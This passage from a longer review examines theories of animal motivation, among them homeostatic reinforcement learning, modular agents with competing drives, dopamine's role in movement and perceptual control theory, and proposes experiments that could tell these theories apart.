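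To explain why an animal would ever return to the spout, Gershman also considers a mixture, αV + (1 − α)U. With α at 0.3, the box initially scores 0.46 and the spout 0.27. After the rat explores the box, the box's score falls to 0.18, so the rat goes back to the spout.

Gershman cites an experiment in which 4- and 5-year-olds could take pencils from a wall. When the researchers asked them to fetch one, most took a pencil within easy reach, but when invited to play, they tended to choose pencils they had to jump for. This fits the idea that children choose goals that will teach them something, though they may just enjoy jumping.

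The theory can also explain why people should avoid information when they overestimate their prospects and seek it when they underestimate them. This prediction is useful only if researchers measure the estimates before they see what people do. The theory is also hard to put into practice, because an agent that already knew V would have no reason to keep a wrong estimate V̂. The agent needs some other way to anticipate that it will do better than it expects, and Gershman acknowledges that he hasn't fully worked out a practical algorithm.

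A defender of a single objective can reply, as with hunger and hormones, that one fixed function is enough if it takes the animal's state into account. The function might assign 1 to "water while thirsty" and 0 to "water while not thirsty". Gershman accepts that we can treat any two-level agent this way by including its current goal and knowledge in the state. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* adds that the boundary between an agent and its environment is often hard to define, so the mathematics doesn't forbid this.

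How much this explains depends on what we add. Thirst is useful because we can measure the concentration of a rat's blood and use it to predict how hard the rat will work for water. By contrast, if we added a clock to the two circling regions, "minus the time" would be a single function that always decreases, but it would contain no information about x or y.

The one-level description also leaves out how the agent might work. Suppose a rat has four needs with ten levels each and can be in any of 100 places. An agent that considers everything at once has a million situations to learn about. Once a two-level agent has chosen a goal, it needs to consider only the 100 places, but it may stick with a goal that is no longer worth pursuing, as people often do. An experimenter could test this by letting a rat set off for food and then making it thirsty on the way. A rat that reconsidered everything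 at each step would turn towards water as soon as water was worth more, while a rat with a fixed goal would tend to finish the trip. Either rat's behavior could fit a single reward function with enough added state, but we would still learn something about how its brain chooses.

### Does the brain use a common currency?

A brain could also combine its objectives when it makes a choice, by giving every option a value on one scale. The evidence for this comes mainly from the orbitofrontal cortex and nearby areas. According to Hayden and Niv, activity there depends on how much reward an option offers, how much effort it takes and how full the animal is, and variations in this activity often predict what the animal will choose. Because the activity reflects so many factors, it may represent their combined value.

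Besides the problem that attention and movement also vary with value, Hayden and Niv object that these neurons' responses to a reward can depend on the alternative. In the 1999 study that first reported such neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, they responded weakly to reward B when the other option was better and strongly when the other option was worse. If they encoded the value of B itself, the alternative shouldn't have mattered. Some later studies found more stable responses, and neurons that encode value might rescale their activity to fit the options on offer because they can fire only so fast. But Hayden and Niv think it is simpler to suppose that the neurons encode a preference between the options, which would make their activity a result of the comparison rather than an input to it.

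Some behavioural evidence supports this. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015), people learned which of two options was better at bringing rewards, and which of two others was better at avoiding losses. When they then had to choose between the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second, they tended to pick the second, although it could lead to a loss and never to a reward. It had been the right choice in its original pair, so people seem to have learned what to choose rather than what each option was worth. A value scale that adjusts to each pair might produce the same mistake, and Hayden and Niv concede that rescaled values can explain other effects of context. But such a scale couldn't reliably compare things learned in different situations, which is the main reason for having a common currency.

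In another study, researchers could tell from monkeys' orbitofrontal activity which of four amounts of juice, from 0.05 to 0.30 millilitres, was on offer. Hayden and Niv reply that the neurons might have responded to the amounts as four different things, as they might to four different colours. They propose showing the monkey two offers of 0.05 millilitres together, a combination it has never seen. If the neurons encode value, they should respond as they do to a single offer of 0.10 millilitres. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run this test.

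Even if the brain doesn't use common values when it chooses, it might still learn from a single reward. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. In actor-critic learning, a kind of reinforcement learning, one part of the system predicts total reward and another part learns which actions to take. The second part could end up always choosing the third action, with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for the four actions. These strengths don't show that the fourth action is just as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. The system has maximized reward without keeping a value for each action. But if the actions brought a mixture of food, water and warmth instead of juice, something would still have to combine them into the single reward the system learns from.

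### One learner or four

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, simulated what would happen if the brain didn't combine its needs during learning. Their agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner, and had an internal level for each resource. Each level started at 0.5, fell by 0.004 at every step, and had a set point of 5. The agent could see nearby squares and all its internal levels, and had 30,000 steps to learn.

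In one version, a single network learned from one reward that depended on all four levels. In the other, four smaller networks each learned from a reward that depended on one level. The two versions had about the same total number of adjustable connections. Each small network estimated how good every move was for its own need. The agent added up these estimates and usually took the move with the highest total. If the food network gave 3 for going left, 0 for going right and 2 for going up, while the water network gave 0, 2 and 1.5, the agent would usually go up.

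The agent with four networks learned faster. With almost no random exploration, it did at least as well as the unified agent did after thousands of exploratory steps. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need provided exploration for the other networks, since a trip to find water also exposed the food network to a new part of the grid. Halfway through, the researchers fixed one of the internal levels at 20. The unified agent then regulated the other three badly and showed no clear recovery, while the agent with four networks continued almost as before. A longer study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested a variety of environments and reported that agents with separate learners also coped better with changing conditions and with more needs.

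The unified agent may have failed after one level was fixed because its reward for meeting the other needs nearly vanished, rather than because it had only one learner. In the 2022 paper, the unified agent's drive was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of its four deviations, whereas each separate network's drive was the square of its own deviation. When the other needs are satisfied, correcting a deviation of 1 reduces either drive by 1. With one level stuck at 20, which is 15 above its set point, the same correction reduces the unified drive only from 225.002 to 225. By the published formulas, then, the unified agent's reward for that correction became about 450 times smaller, while the separate network's reward stayed the same.

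The agent with four networks still has a kind of common currency, because adding up the estimates only makes sense if they are on the same scale. If the food network's numbers were ten times larger, the agent would nearly always pursue food. The simulations show that a brain could benefit from waiting until it acts to combine its needs, which makes separate teaching signals more plausible, but they don't show that it could avoid combining them altogether.

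A fairer comparison would train the unified agent on the plain sum of the four separate rewards, so fixing one level wouldn't affect its reward for the others. If the agent with four networks still learned faster and recovered better, the advantage would have to come from learning about each need separately.

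## Do animals seek reward or keep their bodies near set points?

The agents that Dulberg and colleagues simulated earned reward by bringing their internal levels closer to a set point. This idea is much older than reinforcement learning. In the nineteenth century the physiologist Claude Bernard argued that an animal can live freely only if the fluids inside its body stay nearly constant, and in the 1920s Walter Cannon named this regulation homeostasis. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull built a theory of learning on homeostasis, arguing that a lack of food or water creates a drive and that an animal tends to repeat whatever reduced the drive.

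Hull's drive-reduction theory dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but experimenters kept finding rewards that meet no need. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) cites several. Hungry animals drink water sweetened with saccharin, which gives them no energy. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would work for electrical stimulation of certain brain areas. Animals keep eating after experimenters put food directly into their stomachs. Hull also had trouble explaining why food delivered through a vein doesn't work as a reward, though it meets a need, and why people work for money, which reduces no drive by itself.

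### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin revived Hull's idea in 2011 and developed it in 2014 by joining it to reinforcement learning. They describe the body as a list of levels, such as temperature and blood sugar, and calculate the drive D from each level's deviation:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the first level, h₁* is its set point, and n and m determine how steeply the drive D rises. Reward is the fall in D.

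Suppose that only energy matters, and that n is 2 and m is 1, so the drive is the squared deviation from the set point. A rat with a set point of 10 and a level of 6 has a drive of 16. A portion of food that raises its level by 2 reduces the drive to 4, so the reward is 12. A second portion brings the rat to its set point, for a reward of 4. A third raises its level to 12 and its drive back to 4, so the reward is −4 and the rat would have done better to stop after two.

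Keramati and Gutkin's proof that seeking reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable relies on each reward being the difference between two successive drives. If the animal ends at its set point, we can add up the discounted rewards and collect terms:

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

D₀ is the drive at the start, and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. The sum in the second pair of brackets is the total discounted deviation. The animal can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so the route with the most reward is also the route with the least deviation. Here are three routes from 6 to 10, with γ at 0.9:

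| Route | Drive after each step | Discounted deviation | Discounted reward | Reward without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat two portions, one per step | 4, 0 | 4 | 15.6 | 16 |
| Wait one step, then do the same | 16, 4, 0 | 19.6 | 14.04 | 16 |
| Starve to a level of 0, then eat five portions at once | 100, 0 | 100 | 6 | 16 |

Without discounting, the routes are equally good, because a rat that starves now regains the lost reward when it eats. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable, but this follows only if reward is a change in drive. A rat that instead minimized the sum of its drives would score 4, 20 and 100 on the three routes and choose the first without discounting.

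In this theory, seeking reward and staying near a set point lead to the same behaviour, so we can't tell which an animal is pursuing by measuring how well it does either. The proof doesn't depend on biology, and would also hold if D were the number of pebbles missing from a collection. Keramati and Gutkin turn the theory into a claim about brains by adding that bodily levels determine D, and that the brain calculates reward from those levels and learns from that reward.

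A feedback system could also hold a level near its set point without calculating reward. One proposed test gives an animal 1 gram of food for each lever press, then cuts the portion to an eighth of a gram after an hour. A simple feedback system that presses whenever its level drops below a threshold would switch immediately from a slow, steady rate to a faster one. An animal that has learned to expect a gram should wait as long as usual, still be hungry after one press, and then press in a burst until it makes up the deficit. A burst would be evidence against the simplest feedback system, but not against one that waits for a larger deficit and then eats until it is full.

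### Taste, competing needs and the risk of dying

To deal with the difficulties in Hull's theory, Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the brain estimates from taste and smell how much a mouthful will change the body, and calculates the reward from that estimate without waiting for digestion. On this account, saccharin is rewarding because it tastes like food with energy in it, and food delivered into a vein isn't rewarding, because the animal tastes nothing. Money gains value by predicting other rewards, as the tone and the light did when they predicted water. A defender could add that Olds and Milner's electrodes activated the circuits that normally receive the reward, whatever the body needed.

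An experiment with thirsty birds separated the reward of drinking from its effect on thirst. The birds had learned to peck a green key for water. When the green key stopped working, a yellow key began to deliver water, into the mouth for one group and straight into the stomach for the other. The first group soon switched to the yellow key, then pecked less as their thirst went away. The second group never switched to it. Yet in other tests, the same amount of water satisfied the birds whether it went into the mouth or the stomach.

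Salt is a similar case. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) says that rats short of sodium like lithium chloride as much as ordinary salt, although lithium doesn't replace sodium. The taste fibres that respond to sodium also respond to lithium. But animals seem able to correct their estimates. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 study in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better.

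When n is 4 and m is 2, as in Dulberg and colleagues' unified agent, one need's large deviation from its set point shrinks the reward for meeting other needs. Keramati and Gutkin choose values of n and m that have this effect because strong needs suppress others in animals. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

Learning from reward also looks dangerous, because an animal can't learn by trial and error that a body temperature above 45°C is fatal. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point and could raise or lower its level by 1 unit at each step. In a million steps, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. The agent was punished for moving away from the set point, so it usually turned back well before it reached an extreme. This would protect an animal from dangers that build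 up gradually, but not from sudden ones such as eating a poisonous berry.

### Salt, hunger and dopamine

If reward depends on the state of the body, how much an animal wants something should be able to change before the animal has any new experience of it. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this in rats. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted a solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. Sugar water followed a second lever, and nothing followed a third. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

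The researchers then gave the rats drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the levers appeared without any salt or sugar. The rats approached the salt lever the first time they saw it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the drugs hadn't just made them more active. That night they drank about 21 millilitres of a weaker salt solution, compared with about 3 normally. Once their sodium had recovered, the salt lever became partly repulsive again.

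If a rat had stored only a bad value for the lever, it would have had to taste the salt again before that value could change. Keramati and Gutkin's formula gives the right result if the rat remembers what the lever predicts. Suppose the rat's sodium is at a set point of 10 and the lever predicts a dose of 4. The dose would raise the drive from 0 to 16, so the lever has a value of −16. If the rat's sodium falls to 4, the same dose would cut the drive from 36 to 4, so the lever's value becomes 32. But a simpler learner in the same theory, which stores a separate value for each combination of lever and bodily state, would fail this test because the rats had never experienced the new state.

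Earlier experiments showed the same thing with flavours. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that had tasted salt mixed with something sour or bitter. When they later ran short of sodium, they sought out the sour or bitter taste by itself, even though they had never tasted salt while short of sodium.

Robinson and Berridge explain their result by incentive salience, the theory that a cue's power to attract depends on what the animal has learned about it and on the state of its brain when it meets the cue again. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version that multiplies a stored value by a factor for the current need. A positive factor can't turn a negative value such as −16 into a positive one, so this multiplication alone can't explain the salt result. In *Reward bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues propose that the brain learns a separate value for each need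 and weights it by how pressing the need is. If the weight for salt changed from negative to positive, the lever would become attractive at once.

The dopamine response to salt also depends on how much the body needs it. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats with normal sodium tasted salt, their dopamine neurons became less active than usual. After the rats had lost sodium, the same taste produced larger peaks of activity than sugar did. The paper also says that salt may be the only food that can act as a punishment or a reward depending on the body's state. If so, rats may have special circuits for salt and may not revalue other foods in the same way.

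Hunger and thirst change the strength of dopamine responses. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues found in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* that overlapping groups of dopamine neurons respond to cues for food and water, but that the size of the response depends on what the animal currently needs. This suggests that the neurons signal value after the brain has adjusted it for need. It doesn't show whether the brain makes that adjustment by subtracting one drive from another.

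Drives such as hunger and thirst seem to have their own neurons. Food deprivation activates AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus, which promote hunger. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (Betley et al., 2015) showed that mice avoid having these neurons switched on and come to prefer flavours and places associated with switching them off. Neurons that promote thirst had a similar unpleasant effect. This is close to Hull's idea that animals learn from the reduction of an unpleasant signal. But AgRP activity falls rapidly when a mouse detects signs of food, before it can have gained any energy, so the neurons must reflect a forecast as well as the body's present state.

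### Acting before the body needs it

Animals often eat, drink or shiver before anything is wrong. According to the theory of allostasis, or predictive regulation, this happens because set points move when the brain expects a demand. For example, the set point for blood pressure rises before a fight. Keramati and Gutkin think a fixed set point can explain much of the same behaviour.

Their example is a 1980 experiment in which rats received a distinctive cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. On the first day the rats' temperature dropped. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, so the rats had learned to warm themselves in advance.

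Suppose drive is the squared deviation from a set point of 37 degrees, and alcohol will lower a rat's temperature by 2 degrees. If the rat does nothing, its drive goes from 0 to 4. If it first warms itself to 38, its drive is 1 before the alcohol acts and 1 after it cools to 36, for a total of 2 instead of 4. A rat that learns from reward will therefore deliberately warm itself above its set point, even though the set point hasn't moved. Keramati and Gutkin see this as an advantage of their theory over incentive salience, because the rat isn't yet cold when the cue arrives and has no current need that could make warming attractive.

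They also argue that allostasis allows only reflexes in response to such a cue, whereas their theory implies that an animal could learn an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever for heat when a signal predicts cold. Learning to press the lever would support learning from reward, but a moving set point could also provide that reward. A better test would offer the rat a few minutes of warmth that wore off before the alcohol took effect. If the rat's set point had risen to 38°C, it should want the warmth. If the set point were still 37°C, the rat should not want it, because the warmth would move its temperature away from the set point and bring no later benefit.

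*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* extends this argument to fever. An infection disturbs the immune system, and a high temperature helps defeat the infection. An animal that looks far enough ahead might therefore accept a larger temperature error now to have smaller errors later. Measuring the animal's temperature would not reveal whether its brain had raised the set point or was just tolerating the deviation.

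### Company and goals as set points

The brain may regulate social contact in a similar way. Asterisk describes research from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on circuits in the mouse hypothalamus. Isolation puts mice in an unpleasant state that makes them look for company, and they interact more than usual when reunited with other mice. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* adds that these circuits may signal social state to the dopamine system much as hunger and thirst circuits signal bodily needs. It also cites evidence that hungry animals help others less, as we would expect if one need suppresses another.

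Mice that seek more company than usual after isolation may have a set point for company, or they may just enjoy company more after a break. Researchers could test this by housing mice with more companions than they are used to. If there is a set point, the mice should start to avoid one another, then return to normal when the group gets smaller.

Juechems and Summerfield start from what they call the reward paradox. A video game awards points, but nothing in nature does, so an animal has to work out for itself that the taste of an apple is good. If reward is progress towards a set point, the animal can calculate it. Juechems and Summerfield extend this idea by proposing that people also acquire set points for such things as money, health and status. A student who decides to become a lawyer adopts a goal rather than comparing every possible future, and studying is then rewarding because it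 brings her closer to that goal.

A study of New York taxi drivers found that they tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on busy days when they could have earned more by staying. An income target would explain this, but so might fatigue, if busy hours are more tiring.

Their own experiment asked people to stock a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Pay depended on the number of the scarcer animal, so a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. People's choices depended about equally on how many animals they were offered and on how unbalanced the zoo was. Activity in one part of the medial frontal cortex reflected the imbalance, and activity in another reflected how far a choice corrected it. But balancing the zoo also earned the most money, so someone who cared only about reward would have done the same. The number of lions also had no set point, since more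 of both animals was always better.

The larger gap in this theory is that it doesn't fully explain where goals come from. Set points for water and food are presumably largely innate, but the goal of becoming a lawyer is not. If the student chose the goal because it would be rewarding, and it is rewarding because it is her goal, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that simple needs give rise to more complicated goals that serve them, and that friends and advertising supply others. They admit that they don't know how people compute their goals.

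### Can a drive function fit anything?

Theorists can fit many kinds of behaviour by choosing the set point, n and m, and Keramati and Gutkin sometimes add more parameters. To explain why animals overeat very tasty food, they add a bonus to its reward that doesn't depend on need. With a bonus of 8, the third portion in the earlier example gives a reward of 4 instead of −4, and the rat eats until its level is 12. They show that a rat with no bonus but a set point of 12 would behave in exactly the same way. Later models alter the theory to describe illness. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* mentions one that attributes the loss of pleasure in depression to a distorted drive function, and another that adds allostasis to explain escalating cocaine use.

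The theory's predictions about risk depend heavily on these choices. Squaring the deviation makes an animal cautious. If the set point is 10 and the animal is at 6, a certain gain of 2 leaves a drive of 4, whereas an even chance of gaining 0 or 4 leaves an average drive of 8. Yet Juechems and Summerfield point out that birds take risks at dusk if they need more energy to survive a cold night, and count this as evidence for set points. A bird at 6 that will die below 10 should gamble, because the safe option takes it only to 8 and it will certainly die. The theory predicts this only if we count death as an enormous future deviation, and most of the explanation then comes from the size of that deviation.

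The best reply is to fit the theory to one kind of evidence and test it on another. Duriez and colleagues chose the set point and other values so that simulated rats short of sodium, like real ones, would take only about 10% of their drink from a potassium solution when sodium was also available. They then compared these simulated rats' reward prediction errors with dopamine recordings. Both the errors and the dopamine responses were positive for sodium and lithium and shrank as the rats became satisfied. This is a fair but limited answer to the objection, since the researchers already knew how dopamine responds in these conditions.

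Keramati and Gutkin's theory also predicts that a portion that takes an animal past its set point is less rewarding than one that just reaches it. In simpler models, where reward is need multiplied by amount, larger portions are always better. If reward is instead the reduction in squared deviation from the set point, a rat at 6 with a set point of 10 should value single portions of 2, 4, 6 and 8 at 12, 16, 12 and 0. Experimenters could estimate the set point from how much the rat eats when food is freely available, then test whether it works less hard for portions that would take it past that point. They would have to make the rat finish each portion, because otherwise it could take a large one and leave the rest.

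### Curiosity and play

Kittens chase string and people do crosswords, but it isn't obvious which bodily variable either activity returns to its set point. Keramati and Gutkin accept that their theory covers only rewards tied to a regulatory system, and they call novelty and social rewards a key challenge.

One reply is that exploring helps an animal meet its needs. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* describes simulated agents that were rewarded only for regulating their internal state, yet learned to move their whole bodies to reach food. A well-fed animal might explore for the same reason, if it has learned that it will be hungry later. This explanation is less convincing for kittens, which play long before they have to catch their own food. Marblestone's view that evolution made play rewarding in itself fits kittens better.

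*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* accepts rewards of this kind and treats them as a complement to homeostasis. That is sensible, but it limits Keramati and Gutkin's proof that maximizing reward is equivalent to minimizing deviation from set points, because the two differ once curiosity has its own reward. Suppose a rat at its set point gets a reward of 5 for exploring a new tunnel and loses 1 for the energy it uses. Its total reward is 5 − 1 = 4, so it should go, although staying at home would keep it closer to its set point.

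A theorist could restore the equivalence between seeking reward and staying near set points by giving play or novelty a set point too. To test this for play, researchers would need to keep young animals from playing for different lengths of time, while still letting them exercise and have company, and then measure how much they play. If play has a set point, longer deprivation should lead to more play, up to some limit, and extra play beforehand should lead to less. If the animals play whenever they are safe and well fed, regardless of how much they have already played, a set point would add nothing to the explanation.

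## Is controlling a variable different from minimizing a loss?

In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, an animal stays near its set points by learning from a reward that measures its progress towards them. William Powers and Henry Yin also use set points, but without the reward. In perceptual control theory, which Powers developed from 1960 onwards, an animal acts to make what it senses match reference values inside its nervous system, and no part of its brain has to calculate a reward or a loss.

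*Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (Yin, 2013) begins with a problem that the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein pointed out in 1935. A person's movements depend on signals from the brain, but also on the wind, the slope of the ground and the stiffness of a door handle. If someone recorded every signal that a brain sent to the muscles during a walk home and replayed them the next day, the person wouldn't get home. The brain could in principle predict all these influences and calculate the forces needed to overcome them. Yin doubts that it has the information this would require, such as the mass of each part of the arm and how each muscle's pull changes with the angle of the joint. He thinks the brain instead senses the result and corrects it as it goes.

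### How one loop works

Part of a control loop lies inside the animal. An input function turns something in the world into a perceptual signal, a comparator subtracts that signal from a reference signal to get an error, and an output function turns the error into action. The action changes the world, which changes the perceptual signal.

Powers liked to demonstrate this with two rubber bands knotted together. Two people each put a pen through one end and hold it against a whiteboard. One of them moves a pen around, and the other tries to keep the knot over a dot. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, modelled the second person's behaviour. Along one direction, let d be the position of the first person's pen and o the position of the second person's, both measured from the dot. The knot's perceived distance from the dot is p = o + d, and at each step o changes by

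s × [g × (r − p) − o]

Here r is the reference value, which is 0 if the person wants the knot on the dot. The gain g determines how strongly the person responds to an error, and s determines how quickly the pen moves.

Suppose g is 9 and s is 0.05, and the first person suddenly moves 10 units to the right, which puts the knot 10 units from the dot. Over the next three steps the distance falls to 5.5, 3.25 and 2.1, and it settles at 1, with the second person's pen 9 units to the left. A gain of 99 would leave the knot only 0.1 units away, but s would have to be smaller, making the pen respond more slowly, to keep the loop from overshooting. The second person doesn't need to know why the knot moved, so the same rule would correct for a slipping band or a tug on the knot.

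The knot hardly moves, while the second person's pen nearly mirrors the first person's. Someone who recorded only the pens might think the brain converts the sight of one pen moving into movement of the other. In Yin's example of a person holding an umbrella in the wind, arm muscle activity closely follows the wind, but the brain needs no circuit that converts wind into muscle activity. The wind and the arm both push on the umbrella, and the correlation disappears when the person stops trying to hold it straight.

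According to Powers, a loop gets its reference value from another loop above it. A person might move a hand to keep a knot over a dot, and keep the knot there to follow an experimenter's instructions. The higher loop sets what the lower loop should sense, not what it should do. If the higher loop sent a command directly to the muscles, the lower loop would register the resulting movement as a disturbance and cancel it. Yin puts variables that an animal must control to survive, such as blood pressure and body temperature, at the top of the hierarchy. A newborn baby can sweat when it is hot but can't leave a burning room, because it hasn't yet developed the loops that would let it recognize fire and walk away.

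### Finding out what someone controls

To find out which variable an animal is controlling, researchers guess one, disturb it, and calculate how far it would move if the animal did nothing. In the rubber-band example, the knot would have moved 10 units if the second person had done nothing, but it ended up only 1 unit away, so that person was probably controlling it. If a variable moves about as far as predicted, the researchers make another guess.

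In *Living Control Systems* (2025), Jones, Grice and Abramson used this test on honey bees. They trained 14 bees to land on an orange dot for sugar water, then placed a fan 20 cm away and blew air across the dot from different sides. Thirteen of them landed on every trial. The wind sometimes pushed the bees back, but after trying various approaches they came to favour flying straight into it. Jones and colleagues conclude that a bee controls its distance from the food, with a reference value of 0. But a bee that had learned to maximize reward would also keep trying until it reached the sugar, so this result doesn't favour control over reward maximization.

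People are bad at recognizing what someone else controls, a failure that Willett and colleagues call "control blindness". They showed 102 visitors to university open days a video of the rubber-band task and asked what the experimenter had told the person on the left to do. Nobody gave the right answer. Many thought the person was drawing something, such as two kangaroos boxing, and others thought they were copying or mirroring the other pen. In an online version, 13% of the 203 people who hadn't seen the demonstration before got it right. Telling people to watch the knot didn't help, as 5 of 40 who were told to do so answered correctly, compared with 4 of 39 who were told to watch the pen.

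Anyone who infers goals from movements could make the same mistake as the visitors. In inverse optimal control, for example, if a researcher's list of possible costs describes only the path of the pen, the method will find the weights that best explain that path but miss the role of the knot.

The computer model's pen positions correlated at 0.98 with the real ones. Willett and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the person was controlling the knot and that the drawing was a side effect. The experimenter's instructions are better evidence, because someone trying to mirror the other pen would have moved in almost the same way. To tell the two goals apart without knowing the instructions, a researcher could pull the knot with a thread while the first person's pen stays still. Only someone controlling the knot should move to cancel the pull.

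### Dopamine and the speed of movement

Yin and his colleagues also dispute the view that dopamine signals reward prediction errors. In *Beyond reward prediction errors*, Barter, Li and colleagues (2015) recorded 106 probable dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra, which lies next to the VTA in the midbrain. The mice stood unrestrained on a small platform, and a tone signalled that sugar water would arrive about two seconds later. Most of the neurons fired briefly after the tone or the sugar, as dopamine neurons had in earlier experiments. But a camera showed that the mice also moved at those moments. Over the whole session, including the pauses between trials, the activity of 97 neurons correlated with the speed or acceleration of the mouse's head in a particular direction. In three mice that sometimes got a puff of air instead of sugar, the correlation was similar for both outcomes.

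Barter and colleagues suggest that dopamine sets the gain of a loop that controls the speed of movement. In the rubber-band example, doubling the gain from 9 to 18 would double the pen's first movement from 4.5 units to 9. Too little dopamine would then make movements small and slow, as in Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. Consistent with this, the mice moved when the researchers stimulated their dopamine neurons.

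The figure of 97 out of 106 is less impressive than it sounds because, for each neuron, the researchers tried eight measures of movement and many time lags, then used the strongest correlation. An hour's recording also gave about 120,000 data points, so even a tiny correlation could pass their statistical test. More importantly, they didn't vary the size or probability of the reward, so they couldn't check whether the neurons also signalled prediction errors once movement was taken into account.

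Later work from Yin's group extended the argument to the VTA. In *Ventral tegmental dopamine neurons control the impulse vector during motivated behavior*, Hughes, Bakhurin and colleagues (2020) measured the small forces that mice exert when their heads are fixed in place, and reported that dopamine neurons represent force exerted over time. Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) make a broader claim in the title of their paper, *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*.

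However, movement speed can itself depend on prediction errors. In *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement*, Korbisch and Ahmed (2026) had people reach for targets with a 0, 33, 66 or 100% chance of reward. When people learned the outcome mid-reach, they briefly sped up if it was better than expected and slowed down if it was worse, in proportion to the size of the error. If mice do the same, the activity of a neuron that signals prediction errors will also correlate with speed.

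Experiments that alter dopamine are more informative. When Greenstreet and colleagues stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum, the mice's choices changed on later trials but not on the stimulated ones. A signal that only set the gain of the current movement wouldn't have this effect. Dopamine may both drive learning and set gains, as Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) propose in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*. Even if dopamine only set gains, the brain could still be optimizing something, because optimal feedback control needs gains too.

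### Cells that learn by feedback

Powers and Yin mainly explain how an animal acts. Mårtensson, Enander and colleagues (2025), in *A Foundational Theory for Decentralized Sensory Learning*, use negative feedback to explain how single cells learn. They propose that every sensor signal in a cell indicates a departure from some set point, and that the cell adjusts its responses until the signal subsides. If the cell can't reduce the signal, it passes it on to other cells. In their account, neurons evolved to carry these signals over long distances, and a neuron learns by adjusting its synapses to reduce its own input, so the brain needs no overall error signal or backpropagation.

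One of Mårtensson and colleagues' examples is a hungry amoeba separated from its food by a harmful chemical. It holds back at first, but eventually crosses when its need for food outweighs the chemical's effect. The next time it meets the same chemical, it crosses much faster. This is good evidence that a single cell can adapt, but it doesn't show that neurons learn by reducing their input. Mårtensson and colleagues present their claims as conjectures, concede that they are hard to prove, and invite other researchers to suggest experiments. All four authors founded IntuiCell, a company that works on AI based on neuroscience, so they have a commercial interest in the theory.

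Their theory removes the global objective but keeps the local ones, since they describe each cell as minimizing the signals it receives. It also brings back the dark room problem, because it is hard to see why an animal that minimizes its sensory input would seek out music or play.

*A Programmer's Guide to Cascaded Adaptive Combiners* (2026) describes a more specific mechanism, in which a neuron's inhibitory inputs have fixed strengths and carry a reference signal. Its excitatory inputs can change in strength until together they match the reference. One way to do this is to change the strength of each active excitatory input in proportion to the error. This rule is gradient descent on the squared error, so for a loop this simple, learning by negative feedback is the same process as minimizing a loss. Byrnes's Thought Assessors could learn by the same rule.

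A network can also combine local feedback with a global loss. In *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks* (2026), each round of training changes the connections first by gradient descent on a task, then by a local rule that regulates how active each unit is. Finding feedback in individual neurons therefore wouldn't rule out a wider objective.

### A function that falls over time

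The loops that control actions have a similar ambiguity. Suppose a loop moves a variable x towards its reference value r at a rate of k(r − x), with k positive. The squared error (x − r)² then falls towards 0, so a theorist can describe the loop as minimizing squared error. But the absolute error and the fourth power of the error also fall towards 0, and we can't tell from the loop's behaviour which of these, if any, is its loss.

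Mathematicians call a function of this kind a Lyapunov function. It is lowest at the point where the system comes to rest and never rises as the system moves. *Metriplectic relaxation to equilibria* (2025) states the theorem that a resting point is stable if such a function exists, meaning that the system stays near that point after a small push. If the function strictly decreases everywhere else nearby, the system also returns to the resting point. The converse holds under mild conditions, so nearly any system that returns to a resting point has a Lyapunov function.

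The existence of such a function is therefore very weak evidence for an objective. When a cup of coffee cools, the squared difference between its temperature and the room's falls steadily, but the coffee contains no representation of that number, and nobody designed it to reduce that number. The coffee's temperature also fails the test for a controlled variable. If we put a small heater in the cup, the temperature rises as far as the laws of cooling predict, because nothing in the cup acts to cancel the added heat.

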